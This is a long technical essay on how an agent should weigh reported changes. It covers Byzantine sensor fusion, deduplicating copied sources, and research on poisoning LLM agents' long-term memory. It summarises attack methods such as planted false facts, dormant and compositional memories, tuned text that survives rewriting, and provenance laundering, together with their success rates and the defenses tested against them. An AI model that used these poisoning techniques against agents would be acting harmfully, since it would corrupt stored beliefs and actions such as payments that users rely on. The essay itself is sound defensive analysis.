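| Update | Cost if false and accepted (C) | Cost if true and refused (M) | Bar | Channels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse is closed on Friday | $10 | $200 | 4.8% | 1 |
| The supplier has changed its price list | $500 | $500 | 50% | 2 |
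| The supplier has a new bank account | $50,000 | $1,000 | 98% | 3 |
| A valve is safe at a higher pressure | $10 million | $1,000 | 99.99% | 4 |

The agent should act on the warehouse message even though it is probably false, because a wasted trip is much worse than a day's delay. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the channels fail together, no number of channels can provide enough evidence for the last two updates. High stakes also attract adversaries, so q is likely to be highest where C is highest, and the requirements for the bank account and the valve are probably stricter than those in the table.

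A designer may react by setting a very high threshold for every update. At 99.99 percent, the agent would need confirmation from four channels before it believed the warehouse was closed. Most warehouses don't announce their hours through that many, so the agent would keep sending trucks to a closed warehouse.

Counting only the first consequence of a refusal can also underestimate M. The $1,000 in late fees is the cost of refusing true bank details for one month. If nobody reviews the refusal and the agent keeps using the old account for five years, the cost is $60,000, and the bar falls from 98 percent to about 45 percent. A high bar is therefore reasonable if someone will soon review the refusal, but much less so if the refusal is permanent.

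In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes explains why seemingly strong evidence may not overcome well-founded disbelief. He discusses a report that a Mrs Stewart guessed 9,410 cards out of 37,100 correctly, when chance alone would give about 7,420. If luck and telepathy were the only explanations, telepathy would be virtually certain. But Jaynes thought that trickery, selective reporting and recording errors were each more probable beforehand than telepathy and would explain the numbers equally well. A more astonishing score would therefore have made him more confident that something was wrong with the report.

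Reasoning of this kind sometimes rejects the truth. Educated people in eighteenth-century France dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a colleague announced a method of analyzing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought other researchers would have believed a claimed improvement of 50 percent at once, but they found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. The pair won them over by giving away their programs, which let doubters test the method on data they chose themselves instead of relying on Jaynes's honesty.

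## Combining sources when some may be compromised

An agent asks five sources about a reported price rise, and two confirm it. If an adversary may control some of the sources, a badly chosen rule for combining their answers lets the adversary make the agent accept a false change or reject a real one.

Researchers call this problem *Byzantine change detection*. N sensors monitor the same process, and an adversary controls up to M of them, but the agent doesn't know which. A sensor can be a thermometer, a seller account or a news organization. The guarantees below hold even if the adversary knows when the change happens, has access to all the honest sensors' observations and coordinates all the sensors it controls.

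Suppose an agent has N = 5 sensors, an adversary controls M = 2 of them, and the agent updates once enough sensors have raised an alarm. If two alarms are enough, the adversary can force a false update. If the agent needs four, the adversary can block every real update by keeping its two sensors silent, because only three are honest. A threshold of three is the only one that prevents both. In general, the agent must require at least M + 1 alarms and at most N − M, which is possible only if honest sensors outnumber dishonest ones.

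No rule for combining sources works without an honest majority, just as no test works on a stream that is half false. If two of four sensors are dishonest, they can always imitate the regime that the honest two aren't showing.

### What each rule guarantees

The obvious method adds the evidence from all sensors into a single CUSUM total. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, show that one dishonest sensor can ruin this method by reporting a steady upward trend whether or not anything has changed. To keep false alarms rare, the agent then has to raise its threshold so far that the worst-case delay exceeds a third of the average run length, which is more than 3,300 observations for a run length of 10,000.

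One remedy for a single dishonest sensor is to let each sensor run its own CUSUM and signal once, when its statistic crosses the threshold. The agent ignores the first alarm and acts on the second. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the run length, as it does without an adversary. The agent can react sooner if it divides the sensors into three groups, pools the data within each group and acts when two groups agree. Two groups would not be enough, because a dishonest sensor could block the alarm if the agent needed both groups to signal, or cause a false one if it needed only one.

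Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, allow for any number M of dishonest sensors and for changes that only some honest sensors notice. They study three rules:

- *Alarm M + 1*: each alarm stays on once raised, and the agent acts when M + 1 sensors have raised one.
- *Voting*: the agent acts when a set number of CUSUM totals are above the threshold at the same moment.
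- *Low-Sum-CUSUM*: the agent adds up the N − M smallest totals and acts when the sum crosses a threshold. A dishonest sensor can't force an alarm with an enormous total, because the M largest totals don't count.

The next table applies their formulas to 15 sensors, two of them dishonest, when the mean shifts by half a standard deviation and the worst-case average run length γ is 10,000. D, the average log likelihood ratio per observation, is 0.125.

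| Rule | Formula | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Third alarm | ln(γ)/D | 74 |
| Third alarm from five groups of three | (5/15) × ln(γ)/D | 25 |
| Voting, 13 sensors must agree | ln(γ)/(11D) | 7 |
| Low-Sum-CUSUM | ln(γ)/(11D) | 7 |
| One CUSUM on the 13 honest sensors, if the agent knew which they were | ln(γ)/(13D) | 6 |

The formulas leave out terms that matter when delays are this short. But in a simulation with five honest sensors and one dishonest one, the rules ranked in the same order as in the formulas, with Low-Sum-CUSUM ahead of voting. Voting also requires the designer to know how many sensors will detect the change. If the rule requires 13 votes and only 12 honest sensors detect the change, the agent may wait almost forever, whereas Low-Sum-CUSUM only slows down.

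The 11 in the table is the number of honest sensors minus the number of dishonest ones. Huang, Huang and Lin (2019) prove in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* that no rule can do better when false alarms are very rare. In their proof, the dishonest sensors imitate the wrong regime throughout, as in the example with two pairs. Each one cancels out an honest sensor, so only the remaining 11 provide evidence. Voting reaches this limit even though each sensor sends only one bit at a time.

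Knowing which source each observation came from can make an otherwise hidden change detectable. In the copper fittings example, two hostile accounts out of 40 could hide a price shift of $0.66 forever in an unlabeled stream of quotes. If the agent keeps a separate record for each account, the formula gives a detection delay of about 18 days for that shift, with false alarms at least 250 days apart on average. The calculation fails if the adversary can forge the labels or open more accounts.

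### Five sensors, two of them dishonest

Suppose each of five sensors runs a CUSUM with an average run length of 10,000 observations before a false alarm and about 15 before it detects a shift of one standard deviation. Each alarm stays on once raised, and the agent acts once three alarms are on.

The two dishonest sensors can't make the agent act by themselves, but they can raise their alarms at once, so that only one false alarm from an honest sensor is needed for the agent to act. Each of the three honest sensors raises a false alarm about once in 10,000 observations, so the first one comes after about 3,300 observations on average, a third of a single sensor's run length.

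If the dishonest sensors stay silent after a real change, the agent must wait for all three honest sensors to raise an alarm, which takes roughly 21 observations instead of 15. The designer can bring the worst-case run length back to 10,000 by setting each sensor's own run length to 30,000, but this raises the delay to roughly 24 observations. Protecting against any two dishonest sensors out of five therefore adds about nine observations to the delay.

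Fellouris and colleagues prove that, with exactly one more honest sensor than dishonest ones, this rule has a shorter worst-case delay than voting or Low-Sum-CUSUM at any given worst-case run length. But the worst case may be rare. If all five sensors are honest, the rule still counts old false alarms, and the third arrives after about 7,800 observations on average. Voting would need three simultaneous false alarms, and the wait for those grows roughly with the cube of a single sensor's run length. A designer who thinks compromises are unlikely may therefore prefer voting, or let alarms expire.

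An agent that makes many decisions can also learn which sensors to distrust. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes *Byzantine isolation*, which counts how often each sensor's reports differ from the group's decision and discards the sensors that differ most often. It won't catch a sensor that agrees with the group until the one decision the adversary cares about.

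### Counting origins instead of pages

The theory assumes that honest sensors make errors independently. Errors on web pages often aren't independent, because many pages repeat one origin, and an adversary who corrupts that origin controls all their votes. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) contains a usable counting procedure, written as instructions for a model that grades search agents. For each page, the grader traces the page's support for the claim to its original source.

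1. Reposts, paraphrases and pages based on the same press release or newswire story share one origin.
2. Separate interviews, measurements or datasets are separate origins.
3. A page that only summarizes what "multiple outlets" report adds no origin of its own.

Suppose ten pages report that a supplier is bankrupt. Six carry the same agency story, three rewrite a press release, and one cites a court filing that its reporter looked up. The ten pages have only three origins, so if one is dishonest, the honest ones are still a majority. If the agency story was based on the press release, only two origins remain, and the agent can no longer rely on an honest majority if one is dishonest. The designer should also count a company that runs several apparently separate sites as one party.

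Pages often omit their sources, but shared mistakes can reveal them, as *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains. If two independent sites each get a date wrong 5 percent of the time, and ten wrong dates are equally likely, they will give the same wrong date once in 4,000 cases. If one site copies the other, they will share a wrong date once in 20 cases, so a single shared mistake is 200 times more probable under copying. A shared correct date is almost no evidence of copying. Because the agent must know which dates are wrong to identify copiers, and must also discount copiers to judge which dates are wrong, methods of this kind alternate between the two estimates. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that sites may also copy through intermediaries, which is harder to detect.

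Language models make copies harder to spot. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports tests in which a text-similarity detector never recognized an article that a model had rewritten. Checking whether a report adds new names or quotations works better. Under one set of assumptions about which copies it misses, this check cut the share of reworded lies that a model accepted from 67 to 41 percent, and on real articles the share was 14 percent. But it recognized only 17 percent of ordinary articles derived from the same source, and an attacker can get past it by inventing details. Even one missed copy can do harm. If a detector catches 90 percent of copies, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of nine copies passes as a second origin.

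The agent should remove copied reports before a language model weighs the evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, counted reports and ignored a note that the reports shared a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims about fictional people, places and things. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, but repeating a claim from a weaker source could reverse the preference. Special training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent.

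Asking several AI agents instead of one doesn't help if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed and decided by majority vote still accepted a rumor more than half the time. A judge with access to the original material did no better.

### Another copy or a new source

A second page copied from the same origin is sometimes worth reading. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an origin falsely announces a change, and a 5 percent chance that a page miscopies an honest origin and makes the same false announcement. If every page would report a real change, an announcement on one page has a likelihood ratio of about 17. A second page from the same origin raises it to 80, because two pages are unlikely to make the same copying error. A third raises it only to 99, and further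 copies can't take it above 100. One page from each of two independent origins gives about 280.

The agent should read another copy when it mainly doubts that a claim was copied faithfully. If it mainly doubts the original source, it should look for a new one. A new source is most useful if it would fail for different reasons, because however many channels the agent adds, its confidence is limited by the chance that they all fail together.

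### Do language models prefer better sources?

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured whether models ignore bad sources when told to. They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, in styles ranging from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy texts, and labeled each with its supposed origin. Each model answered 600 questions per condition, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered fewer in some.

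When a good source and a bad one disagreed, OpenAI's o3 gave a wrong answer or none in 1 to 8 percent of cases in eleven of twelve pairings. GPT-4o failed in 10 to 34 percent. But when the only relevant document was a bad one, and the right response was "I don't know", both models repeated its claim at least 99 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in this second case, with error rates of 37 to 71 percent. A planted update is likely to resemble the second case, because no reliable page covers an event that never happened. So a model that chooses well between two conflicting sources may still accept a false one when it is the only source available.

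When asked, the models could identify the better sources. In a test with real news articles, Gemini rated Reuters as more trustworthy than an unknown site but still did not choose between their conflicting claims about the color of Colin Powell's shirt. It declined to answer in 22 percent of cases, which the test counts as errors. For an agent deciding what to store, declining to answer does less harm than storing a false belief. The documents were mostly synthetic, and the models were from 2024 and 2025.

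Chatbots with web search do much better on real changes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them from February 9 to 22, 2026, with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4, GPT-5 85.0 and GPT-4o mini 69.0. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it is the most accurate. In a separate one-day check, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 percent when the chatbots had to answer without options to choose from.

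Over 70 percent of the errors came from finding no relevant page or the wrong one. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered from English-language reports that said 10 to 12 percent. Citations also didn't reliably show where a fact originated. Three of the six chatbots cited the BBC in at most 0.2 percent of their answers, perhaps because it restricts AI crawlers, and mostly found the same facts elsewhere.

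Suzgun and colleagues then added a subtle falsehood to each of 100 questions and tested four of the chatbots on them. Accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. GPT-5 accepted 64 percent of the false premises, and even Gemini 3 Pro, the best at spotting them, accepted 20 percent. The researchers think the models searched for material that fit the question's framing. An agent checking a report should therefore ask whether the event happened, since asking why it happened assumes that it did.

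### When only one source has the news

The first true report of a real change often comes from a single source, such as the one employee who saw a fire start, so an agent that always demands M + 1 origins will be late for many real events and miss some altogether. The theory supports this concern, since none of the rules in Fellouris and colleagues is guaranteed to detect a change that only M or fewer honest sensors pick up.

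An agent that receives a lone report can wait and look for a second, independent source before accepting or rejecting it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* recommends a judge that can return "not enough independent evidence yet." When the report gives a supplier's new bank details, waiting is usually better, because a day's delay does far less harm than paying a thief.

A report of a gas leak, by contrast, can justify acting before it is confirmed. If the report is only 5 percent likely to be true, a needless evacuation costs $10,000, and an hour's delay in a real leak costs $1 million, then waiting an hour has an expected cost of $50,000, compared with $9,500 for evacuating. The agent should order the evacuation without recording the leak as a fact. Because this lets one false report empty a building, an agent acting on a single source should take only precautions that are easy to reverse.

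Sometimes there is no second witness, as with a whistleblower or a scientist with a new result. Waiting for another report would then mean never accepting the claim, even if it is true. The agent should look for something it can check without trusting the source, such as a signed document or a test it can run itself. Its own measurement then counts as the second origin.

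## Limiting what a source can write into an agent's memory

An agent waiting for a second source has to store the first report. Suppose it saves the note "an email gives a new bank account for the supplier, not yet confirmed", and a later cleanup shortens this to "the supplier has a new bank account". The cleanup has turned an unconfirmed claim into a stated fact without any new evidence. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from and treat whatever they retrieve as trusted knowledge.

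### From a document to an action

A memory goes through four steps before it affects anything.

1. *Extract.* While the agent works, a language model picks out what seems worth keeping from messages, web pages and the output of tools.
2. *Save.* The system rewrites this material as short notes and stores them, often merging them with older ones.
3. *Retrieve.* In a later session, a search finds the notes that most resemble the current request.
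4. *Act.* The model reads those notes and writes an answer or takes an action, such as making a payment.

A planted memory has to survive all four. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a stored note may never rank high enough for the agent to retrieve it, and that the model may ignore a note it does retrieve.

Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which outside content enters an agent's memory. A document may contain an instruction to remember something. The developer may have told the agent to save anything relevant. The agent may summarize a long session when it runs out of space, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. They also list nine weaknesses that attackers can exploit in these routes. These include models' failure to reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which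 source a statement came from. Instructions such as "save relevant information" are vague, and once the agent decides to save a note, usually nothing checks it before it is stored. Summaries tend to keep whatever the sources repeat. An agent that refines its own procedures may treat a planted step as proven because it ran without an error.

The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. It was run on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model in both. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34 percent of cases, and 17 percent of what it stored affected a later session. For HERMES the figures were 67 and 65 percent. The gap was widest for plausible false facts that contain no instruction. Multiplying the two rates for this type of attack shows that about 0.5 percent of these facts were stored and then affected a later session on OpenClaw, compared with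 about 27 percent on HERMES.

Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the memory design. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. The design that exposes HERMES to planted facts should also help it pick up real changes, but the benchmark does not measure whether it does.

### What a check on entry can catch

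*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts planted memories by when the harm becomes visible. It reports tests of 1,227 cases on ten language models and three kinds of memory store.

- A *direct* memory is a single record that is harmful on its face, such as a false address for a company's server.
- A *compositional* memory comes in pieces that each look harmless and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together.
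- A *dormant* memory has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as an end-of-month report.

The table gives the share of cases in which the agent later behaved as the attacker wanted.

| Defense | Direct | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Favor reliable sources when retrieving | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Check new records for consistency before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
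| Several defenses combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check stops nearly all direct memories, but roughly a quarter of other memories still work because nothing is wrong with them when they arrive. Favoring reliable sources helps mainly against compositional memories, probably because they fail if even one piece is lost.

With the consistency check, accuracy on clean tasks fell only from 94.4 to 93.7 percent. But the clean runs just left out the planted record, so they contained no true update that contradicted an older memory. An agent that rejects everything that conflicts with its existing beliefs would score well on this test and still miss real changes.

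Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, studied planted text tuned to survive extraction and rewriting, which stop cruder attacks largely as a side effect. Against three memory systems that select and reword what they store, two earlier attack methods succeeded in at most 31 percent of cases. The tuned text succeeded in 77 to 95 percent, with one planted entry among 2,000 genuine ones.

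The defenses tested did not help much. At its strictest setting, a filter for unusual wording cut the attack's success rate to 40 percent, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71 percent, from 86 percent at the loosest setting. Having another model paraphrase every entry and query left the success rate at 77 percent or more. The planted entries still worked at least 90 percent of the time after 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, with the system merging, updating or forgetting entries.

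A model may screen what it saves to memory more carefully than what it uses from memory. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from memories that another component had stored, the attack succeeded 88 percent of the time. When it also decided what to store, in a test on HERMES, the rate was 12 percent. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell only from 85 to 71 percent. The two setups also differed in other ways.

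Content screening has a more basic limit. It cannot identify a plain false statement without the correct fact to compare it to, and an agent that already had that fact would not need the memory. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) demonstrated this with an attack that needed no tuning. The attack added 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, to the memory used in a standard test of recall for past conversations. They made up 1.2 percent of the memory, and accuracy fell from 85 to 30 percent. The screening in Aegis, the memory system Karunanidhi works on, refused none of the 360, though it had caught 83 percent of hidden instructions in a separate test. Dash and colleagues found a similar pattern in detectors built for malicious instructions. The best one caught 84 percent of attacks with telltale wording and 43 percent of those without.

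### Ranking memories by source

If the text gives nothing away, the agent can still use its *provenance*, meaning the recorded origin of the information, including what it was derived from. Aegis does this at retrieval. It gives each memory a score, which in simplified form is

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the channel.

Trust is 0 for outside content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An outside memory therefore outranks one from the user's conversations if its advantage in similarity is more than 0.7 × b/a, where a is the weight on similarity and b is the weight on trust. Aegis shipped with a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, which makes this margin 0.175. Karunanidhi's false statements used the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. Accuracy was 32 percent, hardly better than with no defense.

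He then raised the margin to 0.54 (a = 0.45, b = 0.35), and accuracy rose to 48 percent. To check for side effects, he removed the attacker and marked the memories that held the correct answers as outside content. Accuracy fell from 86 to 4 percent. The agent retrieved no relevant memories for any of the 120 questions, because trusted memories always outranked them. In 96 percent of its answers it said that it did not know, which does less harm than repeating a falsehood, but an agent with these weights could learn almost nothing from outside sources.

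Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works, because an attacker's advantage in similarity is about as large as the normal differences among honest memories. He measured only two settings, so his conclusion about those in between rests on this argument. He instead suggests a quota that caps outside content at a fixed share of what the agent retrieves. This would stop planted memories from crowding out the rest without shutting out honest ones, but he has not built or tested it.

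### A probability for every candidate value

A memory store can also weigh conflicting claims instead of ranking them. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents a prototype called Nous, which holds a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as the database a project uses. Each new claim shifts these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and a claim with a higher reliability (a number from 0 to 1) shifts them more.

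Singh compared Nous with a version that always kept the newest claim, and the two did about equally well on 385 questions about long, ordinary conversations. He explains that the conversations rarely contained contradictory claims of differing quality, and that Nous at this stage treated every claim as equally reliable.

He then had a language model estimate reliability from wording, so that "confirmed" raised it and "I think" lowered it. He tested this on 60 invented scenarios of five kinds. In the four realistic kinds, Nous always found the current value. Keeping the newest claim was right 67 percent of the time, and a language model that read all the statements was right 90 percent. In the fifth kind, the false claims sounded confident and the true ones hesitant, and Nous got every scenario wrong.

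An adversary can create that fifth situation at will. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative tone, they received an average reliability of 0.96. He therefore changed the rule so that a claim's reliability is the lower of two numbers, its source's standing and the confidence of its wording. Confident wording can no longer raise a claim's reliability above its source's standing, though hesitant wording can still lower it.

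In a simulation, four trusted claims established a true value, and an adversary then asserted a false one through a channel with a standing of 0.2. The table shows how often the agent ended up with the false value, over 400 trials per entry.

| Rule | 1 planted claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest claim | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go with the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
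| Bayes' rule, reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes' rule, reliability capped by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the planted claims the same standing as the trusted ones, the attack again succeeded every time. So the protection comes from knowing the source, and Bayes' rule alone provides none.

The defense also failed when the false claims came through a trusted tool that had read the adversary's material and the agent gave the output the same standing as the tool. The attack's success rate then returned to 100 percent. It fell back to zero when the output kept the low standing of the material the tool had read. Security researchers call this bookkeeping *taint tracking*. Singh simulated its effect but did not build it, and he considers it harder than the belief update itself.

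The same rule also lowers accuracy on true corrections. When they arrived through a channel with a standing of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. Accuracy was 88 percent in scenarios with few conflicting claims and 21 percent in the noisiest ones.

All the scenarios were synthetic, and an oracle supplied each source's standing, so the agent never had to work out whom to trust. Singh also ran a small demonstration in which a coding assistant received the false claim that the project had moved to a different database. The demonstration had the same successes and failures as the simulation, including Nous rejecting a true correction.

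### When a claim counts against itself

The formula that Singh prints for the update has a further consequence, which depends on how many candidate values there are. With n candidates, a claim of reliability r has probability r if the value it names is the true one, and (1 − r)/(n − 1) if some other value is. Its likelihood ratio in favor of its own value is therefore

r(n − 1)/(1 − r).

| Reliability | 2 candidates | 3 | 5 | 10 |
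|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 | 36 | 81 |

A claim with a ratio below 1 lowers the agent's belief in the value it names. With two candidate values and a reliability of 0.2, each planted claim makes the agent believe the false value less, so planting fifty of them will fail.

An adversary could use the same arithmetic to make the agent reject a true value, by repeating that value through a channel the agent distrusts. Suppose that two candidates start out equally likely and that four trusted claims, each with a reliability of 0.9, support the true one. The odds in its favor are then 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561 to 1. Seven repetitions of the true value through the channel with a standing of 0.2 would cut these odds to about 2 to 5, and the agent would believe the false value. The same effect may also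 explain part of the damage to true corrections, because at a standing of 0.3 a correction lowers the odds of the value it asserts whenever there are two or three candidates.

With ten candidate values, a planted claim with reliability 0.2 counts as evidence for the false value it asserts. The four trusted claims now favor the true value by about 43 million to 1, but each planted claim multiplies the odds of the false value by 2.25, so 22 of them are enough to make it more likely than the true one.

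Singh reports that his defense holds for channels with a standing of up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. That agrees with the formula for two candidates. With n candidates the tipping point is 1/n, which is 0.5 for two and 0.1 for ten. Singh does not report a flood test with as many as ten. A bank account number could take millions of values, and Nous adds a new candidate whenever a claim names one. A designer who relied on the 0.5 limit for such an attribute could be unprotected.

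The problem is the factor n − 1, which assumes that a wrong source picks one of the wrong values at random, whereas an adversary names the same false value every time. The formula also treats each repetition as new evidence, although all of them come through one channel.

The 1/q cap avoids both problems by limiting the combined weight of everything that arrives through one channel. Suppose a standing of 0.2 means an 80 percent chance, q, that an adversary controls the channel. All fifty claims together can then multiply the odds by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. They also can't lower the odds of the value they name, as long as an honest sender is more likely to report a value when it is true. Four claims through a single trusted channel with a q of 1 percent could multiply the odds by at most 100, not 6,561 or 43 million.

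Under the cap, true corrections from poor channels also count for at most 1.25, so the agent needs evidence from elsewhere to accept them. Until it has that evidence, it needs a safe way to handle them.

### Permission to inform and permission to act

An agent can tell its user that a supplier's email mentions a new bank account without sending any money there. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) bases a defense on this distinction between reporting information and acting on it. A monitor outside the language model records the channel through which each memory entry arrives, and that channel determines what the agent may use the entry for.

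| Origin of the entry | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Trigger actions |
| The agent's own notes | Inform the agent |
| Outside content | Appear in answers with its source shown, but trigger nothing |

Rewriting can't raise an entry's standing. An agent's summary of a web page keeps the page's standing, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received text from the page. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes what happens without such a rule. The agent turns outside content into its own note, which keeps the harmful instruction but loses the suspicious wording and the source. The paper's defense also keeps the record of origin outside the text that the model can edit.

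Before any action with consequences, Louck's monitor looks up where the critical value came from, such as the account that is about to receive a payment. It allows the action in three cases:

- no outside memory supplied the value;
- at least two independent trusted sources confirm it;
- the user approves this particular action.

An approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once. In the supplier's case, the agent can report the email at once, but it can pay into the new account only after, say, the company's own registry and the bank have both confirmed the account, or the user has agreed. This is how Louck lets an agent accept honest information from low-ranked sources without counting the email as its own confirmation.

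Louck checked the rules with a program that tries every possible sequence of events in a small model with three memory entries and at most two sessions. In all 3,270 reachable states, no outside entry triggered an action without confirmation or approval. The program did find ways around rules that judge an entry by its wording, or by a link to its source that rewriting can break. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the guarantee to any number of entries and sessions.

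He then tested the defense and several alternatives on eight language models. The figures show how often the attacker's action went through.

| Defense | Direct attack | After laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judge each entry by its content | 0% | 68% |
| Follow links from notes to their sources | 0% | 47% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

All four allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. In a separate test, Louck removed the option of independent confirmation. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed 77 percent of legitimate tasks, down from 96 percent.

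The guarantee assumes that the monitor labels each channel correctly and that the confirming sources are independent. Louck tested the second assumption on three models. One compromised source never got a false value accepted, but two independent ones did in 67 percent of cases. Two compromised sources that shared a provider also succeeded in 67 percent of cases if the monitor counted them separately, and in none if it counted them as one. This is the problem of joint failure again, and the monitor can only allow for shared providers that it knows about.

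Under the first of the three conditions, a value from a trusted tool needs no confirmation, so an adversary can plant a false value by compromising that tool alone. The two-source rule protects only values that the monitor knows came from outside. Louck names a fully compromised tool as the main remaining risk. A designer should therefore check whether each trusted tool's q is low enough for the tool to decide alone. For the electricity payment, that meant a q of about 1 in 50,000.

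The defense also does not stop planted content from influencing an answer, which matters if a person acts on that answer. It depends on identifying which stored value the model used. Some of Louck's tests identified the value by matching text, which an adversary could evade.

An auditor can rely on the record of origins only to the extent that it is protected against later changes. Louck's monitor links its decisions in a chain, so that altering an old entry breaks every link after it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found that few reported such protection. They also distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false memory can cause an agent to make a payment without being evidence for it, so a log that lists only the memories the agent retrieved does not show whether the payment was justified.

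### What it costs to ask

Louck leaves open how often an agent would have to interrupt its user in practice. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured this on six current models in a simulated office. Over 60 sessions, each agent handled details for twenty invented companies, such as payout accounts and billing contacts. The user stated some details directly, 15 true details arrived only in outside documents, and 30 documents contained planted items. Motwani repeated the simulation five times, under three conditions: no defense, a label showing the agent the source of each memory, and the same labels also enforced by software outside the model. The table shows how many planted items later caused a wrong action.

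| Model | No defense | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labeling untrusted memories was almost enough protection for four of the models. The other two often acted on those memories even though the label was visible. A designer can't rely on a model to heed the label, since an update to the model could change its behavior.

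Some of the low figures in the first column come from models not saving new information even when it was true. Of eight true payout accounts that arrived in documents, GPT-6 Luna saved none and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved three, although both saved most of the true contact addresses.

With enforcement and no attacker, every model completed 86 percent of the 105 requests without involving the user. The other 14 percent came from the 15 outside facts, each of which required one exchange with the user. Once the user had confirmed or supplied a value, the agent stored it as the user's own statement and did not ask again. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, not with the number of requests.

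Showing labels without enforcing them hurt the careful models more. Without enforcement, the system merged entries on the same topic and gave the result the lowest standing of any entry in it. That rule is right for a summary of a web page, but here it also marked the user's own statements as untrusted, so they expired after 20 sessions. Gemini 3.8 Flash then repeated its questions, and 80 of its 155 exchanges with the user concerned details the user had already given. An adversary can exploit such merging to weaken a true belief without replacing it. Under attack, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lacked the detail it needed in 12 percent of requests with labels alone and in 2 percent with enforcement, which kept trusted and untrusted entries separate.

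Enforcement depends on the user's attention. The 5 percent figure for Llama 4 Maverick is based on a user who approves one bad request in ten. If the user approves half of them, the figure rises to 15 percent. It stays at zero for the three models that never proposed an untrusted value for an action. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer when asked. A real user might look it up in the same email that planted the false value, making the confirmation worthless. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defense, so the attack figures are closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

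None of the facts in the simulation ever changed, so it also left out the case that matters most for an agent in a changing world. Under the enforced rules, a value that the user has stated outranks any other. Suppose the user gives the agent a supplier's account in January, and the supplier changes banks in June and announces it by email. The agent would keep paying into the January account, and the user would see no confirmation request because the agent would never propose the new one. In all 990 cases in Motwani's tests where a model used one of two entries, one trusted and one not, it used the trusted one. That is the right choice only if the newer entry is planted rather than a real change of bank.

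A designer could close this gap by having the agent ask the user whenever a newer outside claim contradicts a trusted entry. An adversary might then flood the user with contradictions until the user starts approving them carelessly, so the agent should combine all conflicting claims from one channel into a single question.

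## Limiting how far repeated updates can move the agent

An agent can stop and ask the user about a single change, such as a supplier's new bank account. But a running estimate or a set of model weights changes through many small updates, each of which may look too minor to question. An adversary can therefore slowly plant observations that each pass the agent's check but together have a large effect.

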